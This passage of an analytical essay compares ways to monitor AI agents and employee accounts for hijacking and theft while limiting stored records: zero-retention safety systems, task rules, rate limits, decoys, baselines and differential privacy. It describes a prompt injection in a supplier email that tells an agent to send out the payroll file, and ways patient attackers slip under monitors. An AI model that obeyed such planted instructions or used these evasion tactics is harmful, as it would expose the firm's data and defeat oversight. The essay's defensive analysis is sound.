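The customer has the opposite problem, since it has the text but didn't build the monitor. An analyst at the firm with 10,000 agents might receive an alert for suspected credential theft, find the relevant conversations and ask the employee what happened. The analyst knows the staff and can recognise an authorised security test, so in many cases the firm is a better judge than the provider. But this work takes time and skill, and Gogia thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. A large bank already has people for the job, but a small company may not. Anthropic doesn't charge for its system,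 but the customer's cloud company bills for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data.

Whether an alert helps also depends on who the attacker is. If a thief has stolen the firm's key, the alert should go to the firm, because the firm can cancel the key. If the customer is the attacker, the same alert warns the suspect, who also holds the evidence. Providers reduce this risk by approving customers individually. OpenAI's documentation describes another safeguard, safety retention, which allows its staff to read flagged text when they suspect severe misuse. That seems a sensible exception, but it means that OpenAI still relies on human readers in the cases that worry it most.

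Customer custody also makes it harder to return to old records. Anthropic could recheck its contractors' transcripts only because it had kept them. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, such a search could go back only as far as the customer's retention policies allow. Gogia describes OpenAI's system as a way to detect misuse while protecting privacy, and doesn't regard it as a forensic record.

### The employer as the reader

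These systems may create a record of the 10,000 employees' conversations that didn't exist before. Under ordinary zero retention, the provider deletes the text and the employer doesn't have to keep a copy. Under OpenAI's new arrangement, the employer has to set up storage for the text, and Anthropic's system also depends on stored conversations. If an employee asks an assistant about a diagnosis, a difficult manager or the notice period in their contract, that conversation is now stored in the employer's cloud.

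Most employees probably have more to fear from a curious employer than from a curious stranger at an AI company. A reviewer at Anthropic has no say over their pay or promotion, whereas the employer that receives the software's alerts can also fire staff. The products in Christl's study show how easily employers can put security records to other uses. Anthropic presents the system as an extension of existing practice, noting that its customers have long monitored their staff for insider risk and now want help monitoring agents.

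The new systems don't always reduce employees' privacy. Many employers could already log what staff typed into an AI tool, and some regulated firms have to keep such records. An analyst who receives a Safety Case initially sees none of the employee's words, whereas many insider-risk products reveal some of them.

An employer could also apply the same principle to itself by letting the monitor read the stored text but keeping the keys from managers, requiring two people to approve any human access, and showing employees a record of every such access. The technology allows all of this, since customers set the access policies and audit logs, but doesn't require it. Both companies have designed their products to protect the customer, in this example the employer, from the provider.

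### People who aren't business customers

Private Safety Processing covers eligible businesses and developers who build on OpenAI's models. It doesn't cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that zero retention never applied to those plans. Faisal notes that OpenAI also trains its models on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is also a product for organisations. Consumers, who have the least bargaining power, have therefore gained nothing from the dispute so far.

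This may change. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes plans for private inference and storage in ChatGPT, developer products and future consumer devices. The OpenAI employee who leads the Private Inference pilot called it a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone".

Sealed hardware could protect a consumer much as it would a bank, because an app can run the attestation check without the user's help. Customer custody is harder to extend to consumers, because most don't have a cloud account with its own encryption keys or a security team to review alerts. If the monitor flags a consumer for possibly planning an attack, the account holder is also the suspect, so OpenAI would have to decide whether to act on the alert alone or let somebody read the conversation.

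## The case for detection that needs no profile

Moving conversations into a customer's own storage changes who can read them, but a record of them still exists. Some privacy advocates consider the record itself dangerous, whoever holds it. If they are right, an overseer should find out how many attacks it can catch without a record before building one.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, says that a company can sell or give away the data it retains, hackers can steal it, police can obtain it, and advertisers can use it to manipulate people. EFF wants laws that minimise what AI companies collect and keep. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the same concern about AI agents, which can generate new data about their users and store it beyond the users' reach. The group fears that governments will want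 access to these "tempting datastores".

Neither group was writing about anomaly detection, but a baseline is an especially convenient record to misuse, because software has already sorted it by person. Suppose each of the firm's 10,000 agents opens 40 files a day. Two months of history, or about 40 working days, would contain

10,000 × 40 × 40 = 16 million

file openings. If attackers hijack 20 agents a year, only three or four hijackings would fall within those two months, and nearly everything else in the record would describe ordinary work. The firm can promise never to search it for people who have been reading the parental leave policy, but a later manager may not keep that promise. Anthropic loosened the wording of its own retention rules within six months. Nobody can leak, misuse or demand a record that doesn't exist.

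The firm has several ways to look for hijacked agents and stolen accounts without one:

| Method | Example at the firm | What the firm has to store about employees |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for each task | An agent reconciling invoices may not open the payroll file | The current task and its rules, until the task ends |
| Narrow permissions | An accountant's agent can never open personnel files | Which tools and folders each agent may use |
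| Rate limits | An agent that opens files too fast has to wait | A running count for each agent |
| Known-bad signatures | Software blocks mail that contains a known malicious link | Matches only |
| Confirmation | An employee approves a payment before the agent makes it | The approval, if the firm wants proof of it |
| Decoys | An alarm sounds when anyone uses a fake payroll password | Uses of the decoy |

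Some of these methods still examine a lot of data. A signature scanner, for example, reads every message, but it doesn't need to keep any of them after checking them, because it compares them with a list of known attacks rather than with anyone's past behaviour.

### Rules about what a program should do

In the 1990s, Calvin Ko and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, developed a way to detect intrusions without a baseline. Some programs on a Unix computer have powers that ordinary users lack, so intruders exploit bugs in them to take over the machine. In the method described in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995), an expert writes a specification for each of these programs, based on the program's purpose and the system's security policy. A monitor then follows the program as it runs and reports any violation. For instance, a program that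 changes passwords has to write to the password file but has no reason to open anyone's mail.

A specification describes what a program should do, so the monitor doesn't need a record of anyone's past behaviour, as Denning's profiles do. Bugs don't have to be known in advance either, because the monitor responds to any forbidden action, however it was produced. Ko's prototype detected several known attacks instantly, but that is a modest test for a method meant to catch unknown ones.

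AI agents are harder to specify than password programs because their purpose changes with every request. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a system that writes new rules for each task. An AI model turns the user's request into lists of the websites, files and tools the agent may use, along with the kinds of action that need the user's approval. The model receives only the request and the agent's standing instructions, so text hidden in an email can't influence the lists.

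Suppose an accountant at the firm asks an agent to reconcile the March invoices. The rules let the agent read only the invoice folder and the accounting system. If a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to send the payroll file to an outside address, the software blocks the agent from opening or sending the file. It can do this without identifying the instruction as an attack or having a record of how the accountant usually works.

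An AI model that writes rules will sometimes write bad ones. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes a system called IntentCap, in which a model proposes short-lived permissions and a conventional program checks them before any action takes effect. In tests, IntentCap blocked the violations that researchers tried and didn't reject harmless actions. It's less clear what rules anyone could derive from a request like "deal with my inbox", which might justify reading any message and replying to anybody. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes specifying the right policy as an unsolved problem.

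### Permissions and rate limits

Fixed permissions are cruder, but they don't depend on interpreting a request. The firm can block every agent outside the personnel department from opening the personnel files. Many deployments don't do even this. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, an agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the current task requires them.

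The firm can't rely on agents to restrain themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's permissions to its current task, requiring new authorisation for anything else, and setting rate limits.

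A common kind of rate limit works like a prepaid card. Each agent starts with b credits, spends one whenever it opens a file, and earns r new credits an hour until it has b again. In any period of t hours it can therefore open at most

b + rt

files. With b = 100 and r = 20, an agent can open up to 260 files in an eight-hour day. The accountant's 130 files on a busy Tuesday, which the statistical monitor flagged as an anomaly, would cause no trouble here unless the agent opened nearly all of them at once. An attacker who wanted to copy an archive of 50,000 files would need (50,000 − 100) / 20 = 2,495 hours, or about 104 days. The software has to store only two numbers for each agent, its current credit and the time of the last update.

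Unlike a baseline, the limit slows the thief even if nobody notices the theft. But it has no effect on an attacker who takes 30 extra files a day.

### Signatures and confirmation

Matching known-bad signatures is the cheapest method in the table. It works well against an attacker who sends the same malicious link or hidden instruction to thousands of firms, but not against one who writes something new for a single firm.

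Asking the user can also stop a new attack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes workplace agents that need human approval by default for actions that change something. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users decide what the agents may do alone, with a separate check before the agents act. An employee who sees a request to mail the payroll file to a stranger can refuse it, and no one else at the firm has to learn what the agent was working on.

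However, people get used to clicking yes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a company whose customers approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but somebody who has approved fifty in a row may not read the next one. The firm should therefore ask rarely. It should also have ordinary software display the real recipient and attachment, because a hijacked agent could misdescribe its action.

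Confirmation doesn't help against a stolen account if the request appears in the account itself, because the thief will approve it. The firm could send the request to the employee's registered phone instead. It could also refuse any sign-in from a computer it didn't issue, which would stop most thieves who have only a password. Both measures require a list of devices, but the list contains no information about how anyone behaves.

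### Decoys

A decoy is something that no honest user has a reason to touch. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys, lists fake accounts, files, database records and credentials as the main kinds, and also mentions honeywords, which are decoy passwords. If a system stores 19 honeywords beside each real password, a thief who steals the list and can't tell which password is real has a 95% chance of setting off an alarm at the first login. The system can detect the thief this way without knowing anything about the user's habits.

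Decoy files have had a more thorough test. *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem and Stolfo, 2011) reports two experiments at Columbia University on masqueraders, people who use somebody else's account. *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) gives the details. The decoys were documents such as fake tax returns and medical records, each with a hidden tag. Software on the computer checked every file that anyone opened and raised an alert if it had a decoy's tag.

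The first experiment measured false alarms. Fifty-two computer science students, in four groups of 13, hid decoys on their own computers and carried on as usual for about a week. They knew which files were fake, but still set off alarms:

| Decoys per student | Accidental alarms in the group | Alarms per student |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 24 | 1.85 |

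Location made a large difference. The downloads folder caused nine of the alarms, eight of them from one student. The music folder also did badly, probably because media players open everything in it while looking for songs.

In the second experiment, 40 volunteers who didn't know about the decoys played intruders looking for financially useful information on a coworker's computer, which held more than 100,000 files. The software caught all 40 within ten minutes, 17 of them in the first minute. The true rate of catching such intruders within ten minutes is probably above 90%, because at 90% the chance of catching all 40 would be 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015.

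Detecting an intruder took 3.6 minutes on average with ten decoys and between 1.2 and 1.6 minutes with more. Ben Salem concluded that 20 decoys gave the best balance between detection and false alarms. In a comparison that used 30 decoys, malicious intruders touched nine on average, while people with a harmless or neutral reason to use the computer touched almost none.

Ben Salem also built a detector that profiled how each user searched for files. It flagged every two-minute period of simulated theft, along with 1.1% of the periods in which the real user was at work. A 40-hour week of constant use has 1,200 such periods, so the detector would raise about 13 false flags, compared with 0.46 for 20 decoys. An overseer could reduce the 13 by waiting for several flags in a row, but the decoys did well for a method that used no information about the user.

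At the firm, 20 decoy files on each of 10,000 computers would still cause about 4,600 false alarms a week if employees opened them by accident as often as the students did. A few decoys on shared drives would cause fewer. Decoy passwords would probably be better still, since people open the wrong file by accident far more often than they log in with the wrong person's password.

The response to an alarm can also be more intrusive than the detection. When Ben Salem combined the decoys with the search profiles, one possible response was to record audio secretly and photograph whoever was at the keyboard, who could be an innocent employee.

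### Decoys for AI agents

The human intruders mostly browsed through folders, which is how they came across about 88% of the decoys they touched. A hijacked agent may go straight to what it needs. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports a trial in which an AI agent found a real key that a mock database had leaked, exported the protected records in six requests, and never touched a decoy.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model, with the results below:

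| Condition | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the system identified the agent and cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Decoy key in place of the leaked one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented the theft. The decoy also revealed who had attempted it, which the firm would need to know to find out what else a hijacked agent had done. Both of Ghifiardi's models were very small by current standards, and more capable agents might be better at recognising decoys.

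Honest agents can also use decoys. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy key it found, and lost its access. Decoy files have a similar problem, because an agent will open everything in a folder when an employee asks it to summarise the contents, much as the media players did. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with something reversible, such as a 15-minute block.

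### Attacks that stay within the rules

A patient attacker can avoid detection methods that need no profile, such as rules and decoys. Rules cover only dangers their writers foresaw, and a thief with an employee's password and laptop can read whatever the employee may read. A thief who already knows which file to take doesn't need to search, and so won't open a decoy along the way.

Small permitted actions can also add up to a large theft. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and names limits on such accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems. For example, an agent might send one file a night to the same outside address. A rule that agents may write only to known customers would stop it on the first night, without linking thirty nights of records. But the rule would fail if the attacker had taken over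 a real customer's mailbox. The firm could add a monthly limit on files sent outside, which needs one more number per agent, but a careful attacker would stay below it.

People who favour this approach can reply that the firm chose to let the agent send files. Restricting what agents may do leaves less to monitor. Suppose each of the firm's 10,000 agents opens 40 files a day and sends two messages outside the firm, and that none can delete files or make payments. If the firm's main worry is theft, the monitor can ignore the 400,000 daily file openings and check only the 20,000 messages. If agents can only draft outside messages for employees to send, a hijacker would have to fool an employee to use that route.

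The reply is convincing for agents with narrow jobs. It's weaker for an assistant that is useful because it can read all of somebody's mail and act on it, and it doesn't cover a thief who uses the employee's account directly. AI companies don't rely on permissions alone either. In May, OpenAI (2026) described running its own coding agents with access limits, human approval and logs for explaining what the agents did. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action to whoever authorised it and to contest it afterwards, which also requires a record.

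A log of payments and outside messages would meet much of that demand without recording the 40 files a day. But if the firm linked those entries by employee for long enough, it would again have a record of whom each person deals with and when. It could avoid this by deleting routine entries after a few days and keeping only those that somebody disputes, but then it couldn't investigate a theft discovered months later.

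## Does detection need a baseline for each person?

Rules and decoys can miss a thief who opens only files that the stolen account is allowed to open. To detect that an accountant's login has opened far too many files, a monitor needs a baseline for the day's activity. The baseline could be the past activity of the accountant, of a peer group such as the accounts department, or of everyone at the firm.

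Only a comparison with the accountant's own past requires a profile. To compare the accountant with a department or the whole firm, the overseer can store the group's average and standard deviation and delete the individual figures.

### What each comparison catches

Suppose each employee's daily activity varies around a usual level, with a standard deviation of 1. Usual levels differ between employees, with a standard deviation of 2 across the firm and 1 within a department. An attack adds 3 to the day's activity. All the variation follows bell curves, and the monitor flags only high values.

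A harmless day can look unusual because the day was unusual or because the employee is. Let w be the standard deviation of one person's days, and b the standard deviation between the usual levels of people who share a baseline. Independent variances add up, so harmless days have a standard deviation of √(w² + b²) around the shared average. For a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold must be 2.326 of these standard deviations above that average. If an attack adds s, the detection rate is

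Φ(s / √(w² + b²) − 2.326)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a personal baseline b is 0, because nobody else shares it.

| Baseline | b | Standard deviation of harmless days | Threshold above average | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own past | 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 75% |
| The department | 1 | 1.41 | 3.29 | 42% |
| The whole firm | 2 | 2.24 | 5.20 | 16% |

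The advantage of a personal baseline shrinks as attacks get bigger. The accountant's agent that opened 130 files in a day was 7.5 standard deviations above its own average. The department's baseline would catch 99.9% of attacks that size, and the firm's would catch 85%. A firm that mainly fears bulk theft therefore has little reason to profile anyone. Personal baselines help most against modest attacks in a workforce where each person's behaviour is steady but differs a lot from other people's.

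### How much history a personal baseline needs

The 75% assumes that the monitor knows the employee's usual level exactly. If it estimates that level from n days, the estimate has a variance of 1/n, and the detection rate falls to

Φ(3 / √(1 + 1/n) − 2.326)

A real monitor also has to estimate how much the employee varies. A few similar days can make somebody look steadier than they are, so the monitor needs a wider margin to keep false alarms at 1%. Statisticians calculate that margin with Student's t-distribution, and it is costly when the history is short:

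| Days of history | Detection rate if the day-to-day variation is known | Detection rate if the monitor must estimate it too |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 32% |
| 10 | 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 73% | 65% |
| 40 | 74% | 70% |

If the monitor has to estimate both, the personal baseline needs about seven days of history to exceed the department's 42%. Extending the history from 20 days to 40 adds only five percentage points, which gives little reason to keep years of records.

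The monitor can also combine the two baselines. The best estimate of an employee's usual level gives their own average a weight of

n / (n + w²/b²)

and the department's average the rest. Here w and b are both 1, so the department's average is worth one day of the employee's own history. The monitor can judge new employees by their department on the first day and rely more on their own records as these accumulate. Commercial tools also make allowances for short histories. Splunk's *Print, Leak, Repeat*, about detecting data theft through printers, describes thresholds that combine several tests to avoid false alarms from "noisy or thin histories".

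### Experiments with Unix commands

In the classic test of personal profiles, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. For privacy, they recorded only the command names, not the files or options that followed. They built profiles from the first 5,000 commands of each of 50 users. To simulate masqueraders, they inserted stretches of commands typed by the other 20 users into the 50 users' later commands. The analysts then used six detection methods to score each block of 100 commands, without knowing where the insertions were.

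The methods performed poorly. They missed between 31% and 66% of the masqueraders' blocks, and their false alarm rates ranged from 1.4% to 6.7%, although four of them had a target of 1%. With thresholds adjusted to give 1% false alarms, even the best methods missed about 70%. The test was deliberately hard because the "intruders" were ordinary people doing ordinary work, and a real thief would probably stand out more.

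Some of the better methods also used other people's data. One looked for commands the user had never typed before, and gave more weight to those that few other users typed. It did best at false alarm rates between 1% and 5%, and worked better with one threshold for everybody than with a separate one for each user. Another blended each user's command frequencies with the average for all users, much like the weighting above.

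Roy Maxion and Tahlia Townsend improved on these results in 2002 with a method that tests whether a block of commands is more typical of the user or of other people. A table of earlier results in Ben Salem and Stolfo's *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection* lists its detection rate as 61.5%, with 1.3% false alarms. The method based on rare commands had a detection rate of 39.4%, with 1.4% false alarms.

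Wang and Stolfo (2003), in *One-Class Training for Masquerade Detection*, tested whether a profile needs other people's data. They trained each model on one user's 5,000 commands and, in one version, assumed that anybody else would type commands at random. The models did about as well as one trained on everybody's data, though Maxion and Townsend's method was still better when it kept updating its profiles. When Wang and Stolfo tried to tell each user apart from the other 49, accuracy varied widely between users.

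Every method in these experiments builds a profile of each user, so the results can't show how well a shared baseline would have performed. But they suggest that a system can build personal profiles almost as well without pooling users' records.

### How few measurements suffice

Ben Salem and Stolfo detected masqueraders by their file searches, as in Ben Salem's comparison with decoys, using only three numbers for every two minutes of use: how many files the computer opened, how many actions involved a search tool, and what share of the user's actions were browsing folders. They chose these because a masquerader doesn't know where the victim keeps files and has to search for them.

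They compared the three numbers with a much larger set, the frequency of each of 1,169 applications:

| What the personal model used | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three measures of searching | 100% | 1.1% |
| Frequencies of 1,169 applications | 90.2% | 42.1% |

The larger set did worse partly because the researchers had only about four days of data for each of the 18 users, too little to learn what was normal for so many applications. Using three measures also cut the total computing time from 69 minutes to 18.

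A firm could therefore record far less than it does now. The researchers' software logged more than 500,000 events per user, or roughly 125,000 a day, including window titles and every file opened. Recording three numbers every two minutes would produce 720 numbers in an eight-hour day. The software would still have to observe the events to count them, but it could discard them immediately afterwards.

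The result is limited because the masqueraders had 15 minutes on an unfamiliar computer, so they had to search, and because Ben Salem and Stolfo did not study attackers who imitate the victim. Detection may not have required a personal profile. Volunteers told to steal opened far more files than volunteers who borrowed the same computer for harmless reasons, so a limit on files opened, shared by all users, might have caught some of the thieves too.

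Recording less doesn't always help. When Wang and Stolfo kept only the 100, 200 or 300 most common Unix commands, their results got worse, presumably because rare commands better identify who is typing. Their best model instead simplified each measurement, recording only whether a command appeared in a block, not how often. In related work, Cain and Beadles (2026) report in *Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery* that treating whether an activity happened separately from how much of it happened substantially improved detection.

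### The CERT data

Cain and Beadles used the CERT dataset, the standard test data for insider-threat research. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed this synthetic dataset because companies rarely share records of their employees' activity. It simulates about 500 days of logins, web visits, emails, file copying and device use at an invented organisation, with a few staged attacks. In one, an employee looks for a job with a competitor and steals data on a thumb drive. In another, someone searches colleagues' computers and emails files home over three months.

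*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT dataset. Nearly half used version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 employees are malicious. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, in which five of 4,000 are. A monitor that flags 75% of malicious employees and 1% of harmless ones would flag about 53 malicious and nine harmless employees on version 4.2, but about four malicious and 40 harmless employees on version 6.2. With the same error rates, most of its flags would be right on version 4.2 but wrong on version 6.2, because malicious employees are much rarer there.

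Jurišić and Tomičić also found that the choice of features matters more than the complexity of the model. Some features would be very intrusive in a real firm. For example, the data include personality scores for the invented employees, and several studies use these scores to make the monitor more likely to flag people with supposedly risky personalities.

*Time-Window Based Group-Behavior Supported Method for Accurate Detection of Anomalous Users*, by Yuan, Choo and colleagues, is the closest the CERT research comes to comparing personal and peer baselines, though its system combines the two. The system measures how far each employee departs from their own recent behaviour, and adds the same measurements averaged over the employee's group. Among 929 simulated users, four of them malicious, it ranked the malicious ones above almost everyone else. It also looks at behaviour over many days,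 so this result can't be attributed to the group comparison alone.

*MV-Gate* (2026) describes a detector that performed about as well with 7 to 15 days of history as with up to 30, which fits the calculation above. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) reports that a language model found threats in network logs much more reliably when the logs were grouped by user instead of by pairs of connected computers. This supports linking a person's events, which an overseer can do for a limited period without comparing them with the person's past.

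Synthetic data can't settle whether personal baselines are worth having. The answer depends mostly on how much people vary from day to day and how much they differ from each other, and the designers of the CERT simulation chose both. Some studies also assume conditions a real firm can't guarantee. The model in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), for example, learns normal behaviour from records that contain no attacks. If a firm starts monitoring while a thief is already using an account, the baseline will include the thief's habits.

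### Who gets flagged by mistake

With a shared baseline, the average false alarm rate can hide large differences between people. An employee's usual level might be 2 above the department's average, perhaps because only they handle the archive. In the example, the department's baseline would flag them on about one harmless day in ten, compared with one day in 2,000 for a typical colleague. The firm-wide baseline would flag someone whose usual level is 4 above the firm's average on about 11% of harmless days, and a typical employee almost never.

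Unusually quiet employees have the opposite problem. If someone's usual level is 2 below the department's average, an attack that adds 3 brings them to only 1 above it, well below the threshold of 3.29. The monitor would catch about 1% of such attacks.

Better peer groups reduce both problems. Database security research has moved in this direction. *Verity* (2019) describes an early system that profiled each database user and a later one that profiled each role instead, partly to cope with large numbers of users. But the archivist may be the only person in that role, in which case the role's baseline is still a personal baseline.

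Personal baselines work well for the archivist, because heavy file use is normal for them. They work badly for people whose lives change, such as somebody who gets promoted, returns from parental leave or starts working at night to care for a parent. If a new job raises an employee's usual level by 2, a personal baseline will at first flag about 37% of their harmless days. In the Unix experiment, Schonlau and colleagues noticed that false alarms often came in long runs, so the same person could look suspicious for a long time.

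New employees are also at a disadvantage because there is little data on them. Ben Salem and Stolfo's search profiles produced no false alarms for 12 of the 18 users. But for some users with little data, the false alarm rate was 11% to 15% at the setting that caught every masquerader. That would mean 26 to 36 false alarms in an eight-hour day of constant use.

The obvious remedy of continually updating the baseline also helps patient attackers. Suppose the monitor compares each day with the previous 40, and a thief increases activity by 0.02 a day. After 150 days the thief reaches the full 3, but the baseline is only about 20 days behind, so the gap is about 0.4. The monitor flags the thief on 2.8% of days and an honest employee on 1%. Exabeam's *how behavioral baselines surface risk over time* argues for long personal histories for this reason, though Exabeam sells security monitoring and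 benefits when customers store more data. A fixed department baseline would also flag the thief on 42% of days once the activity reached its full level, without any personal history.

Updating a profile can also cause false alarms for honest users. One method that Schonlau and colleagues tested left high-scoring activity out of its updates to avoid learning from masqueraders. The profile gradually narrowed to the user's most predictable behaviour, so ordinary variation began to look like an attack.

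Sometimes everybody's behaviour changes at once, for example on the Monday after a holiday or when a service fails. If such a day adds 2 to everyone's activity, personal baselines flag about 3,700 of the firm's 10,000 employees. Yuan and colleagues use group behaviour to avoid this, on the theory that an employee whose activity rises along with the group's is less likely to be compromised. The firm can do the same by subtracting the day's average increase from each employee's score. But this can hide an attack on many people at once, because if one malicious email hijacks the agents of a whole department, their activity rises together and can be mistaken for a busy Monday.

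A baseline can also describe a device or folder instead of a person. Splunk gives the example of a quiet lobby printer that suddenly receives unusually large documents. This can expose a thief even if the thief switches between accounts. The firm could similarly learn what is normal for the payroll folder or the archive, and look up who was using it only after an alarm.

### Keeping the baseline on the employee's device

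A personal baseline could be kept on the employee's laptop rather than in a central record. Wang and Stolfo showed that a profile can work with one user's data alone, so software on the laptop could learn the baseline, score each new day against it and send the firm only an alert.

The laptop doesn't need to keep a history either. For each measure, it can store the average so far, m, and a running total of squared deviations, S. When the nth value, x, arrives, it calculates

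m_new = m + (x − m) / n

S_new = S + (x − m)(x − m_new)

and deletes x. The standard deviation is √(S / (n − 1)). For three measures of searching, the whole baseline consists of seven numbers: two for each measure and a shared count. This simple version gives old days as much weight as recent ones, but the software can gradually reduce the weight of old data without storing anything more.

The firm could still send every laptop in a department the department's average, which gives new employees a starting point without revealing anyone's own figures to the laptop's user. Calculating that average requires some people's data, but the firm could use a small group of volunteers, or a technique such as federated training, in which devices build a shared model without uploading their records.

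Ben Salem and Stolfo point out that their models protect privacy by not mixing data from several users. In their experiment, however, the software uploaded the students' records to a server after the students had a chance to review them. The experiment shows that a model can learn from one person's data, but a firm would still have to test how well such a model runs on thousands of laptops that nobody can inspect centrally.

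The laptop also records only its own activity, so if a thief signs in to the employee's account from another computer, the thief's activity never reaches the baseline. The firm could prevent this by refusing sign-ins from computers it didn't issue, as it might do anyway. An agent that runs in the cloud needs its baseline in cloud storage that the employee controls or that the firm's managers can't open.

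An attacker who takes full control of the laptop could switch off the monitor or slowly retrain it. The firm can require each laptop to report regularly that its monitor is running, but a skilled intruder may be able to fake the report. A dishonest employee could do the same, so the arrangement is better suited to detecting stolen accounts than to catching dishonest staff.

When the alert arrives, the firm has less evidence to work with. It knows that somebody at the accountant's laptop searched unusually widely on Tuesday afternoon, but it can't check earlier weeks because the laptop has deleted the details. The firm could ask the accountant first, and have the laptop keep the last few hours of events encrypted with a key that only the accountant can release. An accountant who was in a meeting at the time would have good reason to release it.

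## What differential privacy allows when one person must be singled out

Even when a laptop deletes its history, the alert it sends the firm about an employee reveals something about that person. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a person from such an output. The US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Uber have all used it, as Shafieinejad, Kerschbaum and Ilyas note in *PCOR* (2021). It works well for statistics about large groups, but an alert is meant to single out one person.

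The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. A program M reads a database and produces an output that depends partly on chance. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0, nobody's record affects the output. With ε = 1, changing one person's record can make any output at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

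### The limit on flagging one person

Take the accountant at the firm with 10,000 agents. In D, an attacker has hijacked the accountant's agent, and in D′ the agent has had an ordinary day. Everyone else's records are the same. Let S contain every output that flags the accountant. The probability of S is then the detection rate for D and the false alarm rate for D′, so the definition gives

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate

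A better model or better features can't beat this limit, because the derivation assumes nothing about how M works.

| ε | e^ε | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 2% |
| 4.5 | 90 | 90% | 9% |

Catching 90% of hijackings with a 1% false alarm rate requires an ε of at least ln(0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 4.5. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises that minimum to 6.8.

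If attackers have hijacked 20 of the 10,000 agents, the chance that a given agent is hijacked is 0.2%. A flag multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, and differential privacy limits that ratio to at most e^ε. With ε = 1, a flag can raise the chance to only about 0.5%, so the analyst learns almost nothing from it. With ε = 4.5, it can raise the chance to about 15%, which would justify a closer look. But a privacy guarantee that allows this much to leak is weak.

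Repeated decisions limit detection further, because their ε values add up. If the firm wants a total ε of 4.5 to cover a year of 250 daily decisions about the accountant, simple addition leaves 4.5 / 250 = 0.018 for each day. At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor would then have at most a 1.02% chance of flagging a hijacked agent on a given day.

Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, prove a related limit for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular record is an anomaly. If two databases differ in one record and have different correct answers, any ε-differentially private program must give the wrong answer for at least one of them with a probability of at least 1 / (1 + e^ε). That minimum is 27% for ε = 1 and 47.5% for ε = 0.1, which is close to a coin toss. They count two databases as neighbours if one has an extra record.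 Changing a record then takes two steps, a removal and an addition, so the upper limit on the detection rate rises to e^(2ε) times the false alarm rate, or 7.4% for ε = 1 at 1% false alarms.

All of this applies to whoever receives the output. The firm could send its managers differentially private statistics and its analyst a list of names, but the list would not be differentially private.

### Counts and trends

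Suppose the firm's software counts how many agents crossed the threshold today and reports only the total. Changing one employee's record changes the total by at most 1. The software can hide a change that small by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If the scale of the noise is 1/ε, the reported total is ε-differentially private.

At ε = 1, the noise barely affects the firm's ability to detect a wave of attacks. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the monitor flags about 50 harmless agents a day, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The noise raises that standard deviation to 7.2. If attackers hijack 40 agents at once and the monitor flags 30 of them, the total rises by more than four standard deviations. At ε = 0.1 the noise is ten times larger, and the same attack raises the total by less than two standard deviations.

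The attack is detectable because it changes 40 records at once. The limit for two databases that differ in 40 records is e^(40ε), which at ε = 1 is too large to matter in practice. The noise still hides a single hijacked agent. The firm learns that something is wrong but not whose agent to check, so it has to respond with measures that don't require identifying anyone, such as blocking a malicious link for everyone.

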